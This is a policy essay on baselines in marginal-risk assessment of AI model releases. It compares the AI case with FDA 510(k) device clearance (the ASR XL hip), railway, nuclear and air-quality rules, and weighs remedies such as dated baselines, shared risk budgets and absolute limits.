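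In September 2008, two months after the US clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were having to replace the ASR XL at a high rate. By 2010, the registry for England and Wales put the five-year replacement rate at about 13%, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide in 2010.

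The hip implant's metal surfaces wore against each other and released cobalt and chromium. According to *Framing the failure of medical implants*, high levels of these metals in the blood are linked to inflammation around the joint, and a hip could be failing even if the patient felt no pain. *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System* (Jin, Ran and colleagues, 2019) followed 74 patients in China for an average of more than seven years, and 18 needed the implant replaced. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), Redberg warns that repeat operations can leave people dependent on walkers or wheelchairs, and that some may die.

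Ardaugh and his co-authors think a clinical trial might have caught the problem, because the excess of repeat operations was visible in the Australian registry after nine months. But the registry covers a whole country, so a trial of ordinary size might have needed longer. Even without a trial, there was evidence from abroad, where DePuy had been selling ASR hips for several years. *Framing the failure of medical implants* dates the first Australian reports of high replacement rates to 2007, before FDA cleared the ASR XL.

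This case shows why the choice of baseline matters, though it is often cited as a warning against approval by comparison in general. Without the ASR XL, an American patient in 2008 would have received another modern hip, not a McKee-Farrar. Compared with other modern hips, the ASR XL led to roughly 10 extra repeat operations per 100 patients within five years. A true marginal comparison, using patient data, would have kept it off the market.

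### Recalls and the defense of the route

The Institute of Medicine concluded that 510(k), with some exceptions, isn't intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and that it can't become such an evaluation as long as new devices can be cleared by comparison with any previously cleared device. The Institute proposed no repairs to 510(k) and advised Congress to replace it for moderate-risk devices once FDA had gathered enough information to design a new process.

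The same Institute of Medicine committee saw no public-health crisis. It found too little information to be confident about the cleared devices' safety, but explicitly did not suggest that many, "or even any", were unsafe. It also thought that long use in medical practice gives some assurance about the original devices. That is fair for a device doctors still choose after 40 years, but it does not apply to the three hip implants that doctors stopped using.

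*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices from the 510(k) route that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is FDA's most serious recall category, for devices with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. The study could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those 127 devices (44.1%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices that relied on such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a later Class I recall as matched devices that didn't (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

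The association is strong, but its cause is less clear. A flawed design might pass from one device to the next. Or some kinds of device might be dangerous whenever anything goes wrong, and might naturally cite one another. Matching reduces the second effect but may not remove it.

Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, quotes a further objection from Eric Henry, who advises companies on device regulation at the law firm King & Spalding. A manufacturer may recall a predicate because of a later change to it, or may already have fixed the fault, so the recall doesn't necessarily indicate a problem with the newer device. Henry also points out that many recalls are corrections and don't take the product off the market.

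Most cleared devices are never recalled. A companion study, also described by Schmitt, found that about 11% of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018 had a moderate- or high-risk recall. Class I recalls are rarer, with 156 devices recalled in five years, while the FDA clears more than 3,000 a year. The Institute of Medicine warns that recalls are a flawed measure of safety, but these figures make it hard to argue that the hip implant was typical.

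The 510(k) route is also cheaper and faster than premarket approval for both companies and FDA. MedTech Dive reports that FDA has committed to cutting the total time for a 510(k) decision from 128 days in 2023 to 112 in 2027. Many devices have too few users for a large trial before sale. If every improved catheter needed such a trial, some improvements would never reach patients.

### Keeping bad predicates out

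By law, a device is disqualified as a predicate only if FDA itself removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. A manufacturer's voluntary recall isn't enough. The three old artificial hips were therefore valid predicates, even though surgeons had stopped using them. A 2012 law gave FDA some means of closing this gap, though RAPS notes that it was less direct than some in Congress had wanted.

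In 2018 the FDA considered publicly listing devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old. After public comments, it dropped the idea of judging predicates by age alone. An old implant may have a long record of safe use, while a recent software product is more likely to have modern security.

The 2023 draft guidance instead recommends choosing a predicate that:

- FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods;
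- still performs as safely as expected;
- has no unresolved safety problem in its design or use;
- has had no recall because of its design.

None of this is binding. A manufacturer with no better predicate can cite a flawed one and explain how the new device deals with the flaw.

Even so, the industry group AdvaMed and the device maker Abbott asked FDA to withdraw the draft, arguing that it had no basis in existing law and would make decisions less predictable (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Commentors ask FDA to withdraw 510(k) and thermal effects guidances*). FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the draft on an "Under Construction" list, below two priority lists.

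Better predicates wouldn't solve every problem, because "equivalent" can also be interpreted too broadly. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, explains that loose readings of "intended use" have allowed significantly altered and even novel devices to pass as equivalent to established ones. The FDA published draft guidance on surgical robots in September 2026. The agency wants to finalize it quickly, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

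### The railway rule against getting worse

Under the French railway principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), a new rail system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. The comparison is of total risk, so a new metro line may have slightly more accidents at its doors if a reduction in collisions makes up for them.

European Union rules allow a similar comparison. A training presentation for the French railway company SNCF (Castellani, 2017) lists three ways to judge a hazard: following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar "reference system", or estimating the frequency and severity of accidents directly. An independent body then assesses the work.

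The European Union's (2013) regulation for these assessments requires that a reference system has proved acceptably safe in use and still qualifies for approval. The three discontinued hips would not have met that condition. Only significant changes need the full procedure. When a railway decides whether a change is significant, it must consider the change together with recent smaller ones, and whether it could be reversed.

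A rule that lets risk rise by a small amount t at each step allows a total rise of up to n × t after n steps, as in the earlier calculation for AI releases. If t is zero, the rule allows no rise, however long the chain is.

Suppose 3% of artificial hips of a certain type need replacing within five years, and each new model is allowed to be up to half a percentage point worse than the last. After 20 models the rate can reach 13%, the figure for the ASR XL. The half-point steps are invented, and nobody has shown that the ASR XL's rate arose this way. Under the stricter rule, which allows no worsening, the rate stays at or below 3% after any number of models. The baseline moves under both rules, so a moving baseline isn't enough to cause risk creep. Risk creep also requires a rule that tolerates some worsening and the lack of a separate cap on total risk like those that nuclear and air-quality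 regulators use.

A moving baseline can even reduce risk if each system must match the latest one. Once a model brings the rate down to 2.5%, its successors have to match that. This doesn't work if manufacturers can choose an older, worse predicate, as they often can under 510(k).

On paper, 510(k) is also a "no worse" rule, since a device with new technology must be "as safe and effective" as its predicate. FDA cleared the ASR XL hip implant without anyone agreeing to a small increase in risk. The agency had no clinical study showing how the new combination of features would perform, and the chain of predicates began with hip implants that had failed. A "no worse" rule only keeps risk from rising above its starting level, which may already be too high.

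### When measurement lets the risk drift

The stricter rule also depends on good measurement. If a new hip has a true replacement rate of 3.5%, against 3% for the old one, and a trial has 1,000 patients in each group, the new hip will by chance do at least as well as the old one in more than a quarter of such trials. If the regulator accepts any result that isn't significantly worse, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, the new hip passes about 85% of the time. In practice, the "no worse" rule then allows devices that are somewhat worse, and smaller trials let through larger differences.

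This problem is harder for railways. In *Is it safe enough?*, van Veen (2014) notes that serious accidents on European railways are very rare, which leaves little data for comparing two systems. If the old system has one serious accident every 20 years on average, a new one that is twice as dangerous still has about a 61% chance of running for five years without any. Engineers therefore have to rely on calculations, which become less certain as systems become more complex. GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one, but it can't guarantee that the comparison between them is sound.

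### Comparison with AI releases

AI developers mostly use the more lenient kind of rule. The words "meaningfully" in OpenAI's competitor clause and "material" in Thinking Machines' case for Inkling both allow a small increase in risk.

A strict "no worse" rule would sacrifice more benefits in AI than in railways. Better engineering usually makes new trains safer, so the rule blocks few that anyone wants. But an AI model that is better at finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. Applied to open-weight models, the rule would have stopped Z.AI from publishing GLM-5.3, and people who repair software would have lost whatever help it gives them.

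The rule would also protect people less if applied to open-weight AI models. A patient receives one hip implant, and a new train usually replaces an old one, so the risk per person stays level if each product is no worse than the last. Older open-weight models remain available after a new one is released, so total risk stays level only if use of the new model fully replaces use of the older ones.

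| | 510(k) devices | European railways | Open-weight AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks before release? | FDA | The railway, with an independent assessor | Mainly the developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Can the product be withdrawn? | Yes, but removing an implant takes surgery | Usually, by taking it out of service | No |
| Can investigators trace harm to it? | Often, through registries and incident reports | Usually, since accidents happen in known places | Rarely, if the model ran on a private computer |
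| Can a bad baseline be disqualified? | Only by FDA or a court | Yes, if it would no longer qualify for approval | No general rule exists |

The differences mostly make the AI case worse. The FDA was an outside authority with legal powers, and it still cleared the ASR XL hip implant. When the implant failed, two national registries had the data to count the repeat operations and identify the product. Nobody keeps a similar register of what people do with downloaded models.

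The hip is weak evidence about how often such failures happen, though. Ardaugh and his co-authors chose it because it had gone wrong, and some implants that work well probably have equally tangled family trees. Medical devices and trains also harm people mainly by accident. They can be a useful comparison for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but they provide no evidence on whether a criminal denied one model would switch to another.

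Disqualifying a baseline also has a different effect for AI models than for medical devices. If the FDA bars a recalled hip implant as a predicate, manufacturers have to compare new implants with a better one, and surgeons have normally stopped using the recalled one already. If AI developers agreed to leave GLM-5.3 out of their comparisons, criminals could still download it. The comparison would then show whether a new model meets a chosen safety standard, but no longer how much its release adds to the existing danger.

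## Ways to fix the baseline

AI developers have not agreed on a common baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a fixed baseline is consistent but may put careful developers at a disadvantage, while a moving one adapts to changes in the world but allows risk to creep up. The Forum adds that a developer may not be able to keep to a fixed baseline without industry-wide or international rules. A moving baseline also lets the least responsible developer shift the standard for everyone with one reckless release.

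The Forum mentions a possible compromise in which developers would commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current industry standard, and share enough information for others to check what that standard is. This resembles the railway rule GAMAB, applied to safeguards instead of total risk. It would stop safeguards from eroding, but risk would still rise if models became more capable while safeguards stayed the same. It would also help little with open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

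### Baselines with a date

Anthropic and OpenAI each use a past year as the baseline for a test of weapons risk. In Anthropic's current policy, a footnote to the threshold on new biological or chemical weapons sets the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI considers whether a model gives novices meaningful help toward known biological or chemical weapons, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

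OpenAI's baseline fixes all tools as of a set date, while Anthropic's fixes only the AI models. In the earlier invented laboratory test, 24 of 100 volunteers succeeded with the best models of 2023 and 54 with the new model. Suppose cheaper laboratory kits have since gone on sale, and 34 volunteers would now succeed with the 2023 models. Compared with the world in 2023, the new model's uplift is 30 successes, but 10 of those come from the kits. If only the AI models are held at their 2023 level, the uplift is 20. The Forum objects to fixed standards partly because threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and Anthropic's wording avoids most of that problem.

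Neither company uses its date throughout. Anthropic gives no year for its threshold on known weapons. OpenAI gives no date for its lowest weapons tier, which refers to publicly available information and search engines, or for its lowest cyberattack tier, which refers to "publicly available resources". A reader could take "publicly available resources" to include GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. OpenAI's highest cyber tier avoids the issue because it uses no baseline and instead describes an ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

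Dated baselines also get harder to test over time. Developers retire old closed models, and each year it is harder to find volunteers who have never learned anything from a chatbot. Open-weight models help because nobody can withdraw them. A tester in 2030 will still be able to run Llama 2 exactly as Meta published it in 2023, although it was not the best model of that year.

The main objection to a baseline fixed at a past date is that it puts careful developers at a disadvantage. One reply is that the date only affects how danger is measured. A company can measure a model's danger against 2021 and still take rivals into account when it chooses safeguards, as OpenAI does. That removes the disadvantage, but then the fixed baseline doesn't prevent any releases.

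Tying the baseline to a date also doesn't limit the combined risk of several models. Suppose each model may add up to 0.30 percentage points to the 2023 risk level, and ten companies each release a chatbot that adds 0.10 points of accident risk. Each chatbot is well within the limit, but the total rises by 1.00 point because accidents at one company don't replace accidents at another. A per-model limit measured from a dated baseline caps the total only if the models' risks fully substitute for one another.

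### Publishing two comparisons

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they use. A stronger rule would require them to publish results against both. In the earlier example of 20 releases, the yearly risk of a severe attack starts at 0.10% and each release adds 0.05 percentage points. The twentieth developer would have to report an increase of 0.05 percentage points over the nineteenth release and of 1.00 percentage point over the starting level.

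A developer can use the smaller figure to judge whether withholding its model would prevent harm, while a government can use the larger one to judge whether existing defenses are still adequate. Williams and colleagues similarly note that the appropriate baseline may depend on the context or objective.

Even a moving baseline needs a more exact definition than most companies give. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a baseline with current AI could include the company's own systems or only its competitors' systems. If one company makes all 20 releases and includes its own systems in the baseline, it never reports more than 0.05 points. If it leaves them out, its twentieth report shows the full 1.00 point. Leaving them out would stop a company from making a large increase look small by splitting it into releases.

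Reporting both numbers doesn't prevent a release, and a company can put the smaller one in its announcement and the larger one in an appendix. Reporting both may also require another control group, which would add much more expense to a laboratory trial than to a benchmark comparison.

Still, acting on the aggregate risk requires knowing what it is. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also recommends that developers prepare to reduce that risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. They can't tell when that time is near if every published figure leaves out the risk that had already accumulated.

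### An absolute limit

An absolute limit is a level of risk that a developer may not exceed, whatever its competitors do. The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) comes close to setting one. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define levels of dangerous ability, called systemic risk tiers, and explain how they use them to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. They may go ahead only if it is, with no exception for companies whose rivals are careless. The decision must include a safety margin for tests that understate what a model can do and for safeguards that people get around.

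However, each company writes its own tiers. At least one tier has to be above the model's current level, so a company whose model reaches the top tier must add a higher one. This keeps the scale useful for spotting the next danger, but it also lets the scale extend upward as models become more capable. The company has to justify its choices, but the Code sets no numerical limit on them.

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, AI developers mostly set their limits as capability thresholds rather than levels of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a limit on total risk as most suitable for risks that AI creates, such as rogue AI. For risks that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, it usually prefers a limit on the increase caused by AI. A developer could therefore reasonably limit the total risk of loss of control, and limit the increase in hacking risk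 from a baseline fixed at a specific date.

Thresholds should be set below the limit to allow for uncertainty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests, as an example, setting the threshold for open-weight models halfway to the level of a human expert. It also describes a stricter test, which requires the upper end of a trial's confidence interval to be below the limit. If the interval includes the limit, researchers should run a larger trial.

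The choice of test would have mattered in the eight-week laboratory trial described earlier. With all the tasks pooled, the central estimate was about a 1.4-fold increase in the success rate with AI, but the interval extended to 2.6-fold. If the limit had been a doubling, the models would have passed on the central estimate and failed on the upper end of the interval. That failure would have justified a larger trial, since it would not have shown that the models were dangerous.

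The main objection to an absolute limit, which Anthropic gave when it dropped its own, is that a company that stops alone may lose its influence while others continue. The natural reply is to apply the limit to every developer, and Anthropic agrees. Its policy describes third-party governance of all relevant frontier developers as probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. The third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. Until such governance exists, independent auditors or standards bodies could do some of this work voluntarily.

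### Running totals in nuclear power and air quality

In two other fields, US regulators already limit accumulated increases in risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, covers changes to licensed nuclear plants. An operator that wants to test a backup pump less often, for example, estimates how much the change would raise the plant's core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that badly damage the reactor's fuel.

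| Increase in core-damage frequency per reactor-year | Normal treatment |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | The regulator considers the change, usually without requiring the plant's total |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | The regulator considers it if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | The regulator would not normally consider it |

Operators also have to track the cumulative effect of earlier changes, because even very small increases add up. If a plant made 100 changes that each added slightly less than 1 in 1,000,000, together they would add almost 1 in 10,000, nearly all the total risk the guideline allows. The guide therefore combines a limit on each change with a check on the total and a record of past changes. Marginal-risk reasoning about AI releases often includes only the limit on each change.

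The guide applies to each plant separately. The United States has more than 90 power reactors, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, the country could expect about one core-damage accident per century. A similar rule for AI developers would limit each company's risk but not the industry's total risk.

Under the Clean Air Act, companies in some areas share a limit on how much pollution they can add. In 1977 Congress added rules to prevent "significant deterioration" in places where the air was cleaner than national standards required. Each area's baseline is generally its pollution level when the first major new source applied for a permit after a date set by the rules. Pollution may rise above the baseline by only a fixed amount, called an increment. For sulfur dioxide, the annual average may rise by 2 micrograms per cubic meter in large national parks and by 20 in most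 other areas.

Suppose one factory in an ordinary area adds 12 micrograms, and a second applies to add 10. The second application would fail, although that factory would pollute less than the first, because together they would add 22, which is over the limit. The second factory's owner can install better filters or get another source to cut emissions, since reductions make room under the limit. The national air-quality standards still apply, so an area can't use its full increment if that would violate them.

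Both precedents depend on measurements that AI developers don't have. Air-quality officials can measure sulfur dioxide, and nuclear engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail. The Frontier Model Forum notes that estimates of frontier AI risk are more qualitative, and that any numbers often come from experts rather than historical data.

### A shared budget or a speed limit

A risk budget for AI would work like a pollution increment. Governments or developers would agree on the total risk that new models may add above a baseline set at a fixed date, and each release would use up part of that total.

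In the Clean Air Act example, the first factory to apply got the most room to pollute. The same rule for AI could make companies rush to release models before the risk budget ran out. Auctioning the budget or reserving part of it for later applicants would weaken that incentive. Counting only the risk each developer's model adds would also help, because a company that trails the frontier would use little or none of the budget if misusers could easily switch between models.

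Under a risk budget, developers can keep publishing, but near the limit they can do so only about as fast as defenses improve. Suppose the limit is 0.30 points above the starting level, so the total may rise to 0.40%, and defenders remove a tenth of the existing risk between releases. The thirteenth release would be the first to exceed the limit, by a very small margin, and its developer would have to wait for only one more round of defensive work before publishing. Near the limit, each round frees up about 0.04 points for the next release.

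In *marginal risk is bs*, Krueger briefly mentions the related idea of allowing a certain rate of increase, though he says he hasn't seen anyone propose it. A rate would stop a developer from evading the limit by taking smaller steps, since ten small releases in a year would count the same as one large one. Developers would have to share the rate, though. If ten companies could each add 0.10 points a year, the total could rise by one point a year.

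Even a shared speed limit doesn't cap the total risk. At 0.10 points a year, the 20 releases would take ten years and raise the risk to the same 1.10%. The slower pace does give defenders time. If they remove a fifth of the risk each year, the total levels off at 0.50%, but if they stop improving defenses, it keeps rising. A budget is safer in that case because releases stop once it is used up.

A real budget would need a substitute for the yearly risk, which nobody can measure precisely enough. It could use the success rate of novices at a standard, harmless laboratory task. If 55% succeed without AI and each new model adds 4 points, a 15-point limit on the total increase would block the fourth model. With 77 people in each group, a trial comparing the fourth model with no AI would have about a 67% chance of finding a statistically significant increase. The chance would be about 13% if the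 trial compared it with the third model instead.

### Comparing only with assessed models

Another remedy limits which models can serve as a baseline. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a company can avoid some work by showing that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the safety chapter came out in July 2025, or it has been through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
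2. The company knows enough about how it works. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, and for others if the company has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights.
3. There is no other good reason to think its risk is unacceptable.

The new model must then raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on quick benchmarks, and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. The company may disregard minor increases in capability if they don't materially increase the risk.

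A model that qualifies needs no independent outside evaluation before release. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, its developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report. When OpenAI reviews a model's report every six months, it uses this status as one reason not to update the report.

The rules on reference models leave unclear whether a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one. Suppose the original reference model scores 50 on a benchmark, and the company treats an increase of 2 points as minor. A model that scores 52 can qualify. If that model can then serve as the reference, a model that scores 54 can also qualify, even though it is 4 points above the original. After ten such steps, the score reaches 70.

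The stricter reading seems more natural, because a newer model can become a reference only after a "full" assessment, and the Code describes similarly safe models as having parts of that assessment reduced or left out. On this reading, the model that scores 54 must be compared with the original, and it fails. But a company could argue that its shortened assessment was the full one required for that model. The AI Office could resolve the ambiguity with a one-sentence clarification.

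Even with chains, these rules are stricter than the 510(k) route for medical devices. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. A company also can't cite a rival's newer model if the rival never assessed it. The weak point is the exemption for models from before July 2025, which resembles the one for devices sold before 1976, though the third condition excludes old models known to be dangerous.

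Another approach is to choose baseline models by their record of harm. Google once did this in a version of its framework quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, which allowed adjustments to security when a model was not meaningfully different from widely available ones that had not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". This test works poorly for open-weight models, because investigators can rarely trace harm to them.

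The Code also has a moving baseline. Its security requirements don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This makes sense for theft, since a thief has little reason to steal a model that is worse than a free one. But the exemption covers more models each time a developer publishes better weights. The Code also doesn't specify how to compare models with different strengths, such as when one is better at biology and the other at hacking.

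### The rules applied to 20 releases

The table applies each rule to the 20-release example. It assumes perfect substitution and no improvement in defenses. The limits are invented.

| Rule | Result | Yearly risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Moving baseline, at most 0.05 points per release | All 20 pass | 1.10% |
| Same rule, with both comparisons published | All 20 pass, and the last developer reports +0.05 and +1.00 | 1.10% |
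| Dated baseline, at most 0.30 points above the start | The seventh release fails | 0.40% |
| Absolute limit of 0.50% | The ninth fails | 0.50% |
| Shared budget of 0.30 points | The seventh fails | 0.40% |
| Shared speed limit of 0.10 points a year | All 20 pass, over ten years | 1.10% |
| Direct comparison with an assessed model, ignoring increases up to 0.05 points | The second needs a full assessment | Depends on the assessments |

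The sixth release brings the increase to exactly 0.30 points, and the seventh would make it 0.35. The seventh developer can fairly complain that its model adds no more than each of the first six did. The owner of the second factory has the same complaint under the Clean Air Act. But if the total matters, someone has to be refused when it reaches the limit, and order of arrival is only one way to choose whom.

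The dated baseline and the shared budget give the same result here because only the most dangerous model matters under perfect substitution. They differ for accidents. The ten chatbots that each add 0.10 points would all pass under the dated baseline, but a shared budget of 0.30 points would stop the fourth.

### Scrutiny based on distance from the frontier

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts comparison with other models as one source of evidence but warns against relying on it alone. Many models already in circulation lack sufficient safeguards, so a developer can usually find one to compare its own model with.

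*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI and Concordia AI published in November 2026, gives such comparisons a larger role. It adjusts the amount of testing to a model's position relative to the best closed models:

- Models that exceed the closed frontier need the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring.
- Models level with it need standardized tests and shared safety guidance.
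- Models well below it need only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and the open-source community.

Testing open-weight models lightly when they trail the closed frontier saves effort on models that are unlikely to surprise anyone. But the closed frontier keeps advancing. Suppose open-weight models stay 10 points behind closed models on some scale of dangerous ability, and an open-weight release becomes unacceptable at 70. When the best closed model reaches 80, the best open-weight model reaches 70. It is as far behind as its harmless predecessors were, so it gets the same light testing.

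GLM-5.3 shows that this could happen. It was a large step up for downloadable models, but it was far behind the best closed models of July on the browser test described earlier. Judged by that gap, it could have counted as needing less scrutiny.

The framework partly addresses this problem by also sorting models into green, yellow and red zones. Under it, developers should suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line, however far it is behind the frontier. But a developer that has run only simplified tests may not notice that its model has crossed one.

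A better argument for lighter testing is that by the time an open-weight model reaches a given ability, closed models with similar ability have usually been in use for months, and their developers have learned how people misuse them. That experience can help identify which tests matter, but it is less informative about what happens without safeguards, so it can't replace worst-case testing. Developers could avoid the problem by reducing testing for models behind the frontier only when those models are also clearly below every red line.

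### Who could keep the total

Someone has to maintain a running total, and individual developers are poorly placed to do so. They can't see inside their rivals' closed models, and each benefits from a low figure for its own.

The EU's AI Office comes closest to filling this role. Companies that follow the Code send the office a report before putting a model on the market, including test results and an outline of how they plan to develop the model over the next six months. The office could therefore anticipate some increases in risk. But companies assess risk model by model, and the Code doesn't require anyone to add up the results. The European Commission also notes that the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

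The Frontier Model Forum could move faster, since its members already share information. It lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, so its total would leave out DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot, whose releases have raised the open-weight baseline the most. The members would also be assessing their own releases.

Government testers such as the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI can test any open-weight model without permission, and both already estimate how far such models trail closed ones. To track accumulated risk, they would have to keep some of the same tests for years and compare each new model with the original baseline, making the same effort each time to elicit the model's most dangerous capabilities. For closed models, they would need the developers' cooperation or a law requiring access.

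A testing institute could publish an estimate of the total risk from AI releases next year without any new powers. Enforcing a limit on that total would be harder, because blocking a release that would exceed it requires legal authority over the developer, and no national government has that authority over every company that can publish model weights. Governments could start with the measurement, which would at least show whether the total is rising fast enough to justify enforcing a limit.

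### When a dangerous model is already public

Suppose the first six releases have brought the risk to the agreed limit of 0.40%. A developer outside the agreement then publishes an open-weight model that raises it to 0.80%. A careful company has a useful model that would have brought the risk to 0.45% if the outside developer had done nothing. That exceeds the fixed limit, but if everyone intent on misuse would choose the outside developer's model anyway, releasing the company's model adds no risk. Withholding the model would then deprive honest users of its benefits without making anyone safer.

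This is the strongest case against applying a fixed limit mechanically, but it doesn't cover accidents. An exception makes sense if the company can show that misusers would switch, and if its model adds little accident risk.

The exception doesn't have to raise the limit for everyone. The rule could allow models that add nothing to the current 0.80% risk and refuse any that would raise it to 0.85%. This temporary ceiling would fall as defenders reduced the risk, until the original limit applied again. Without such a ceiling, companies that wanted to publish more dangerous models would benefit whenever someone else broke the agreement.

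A fixed baseline also remains useful for deciding how much defensive work is needed. Under the framework by Z.AI and Concordia AI, if developers discover after publication that an open-weight model belongs in the red zone, the response has to shift to the whole ecosystem, which could mean repairing software faster or screening more orders for synthetic DNA. Governments can use a fixed baseline to see that the risk is 0.40 points above the agreed limit and that defenses have to improve by at least that much. If the baseline moved, the next developer to publish an equally dangerous model would report no increase.
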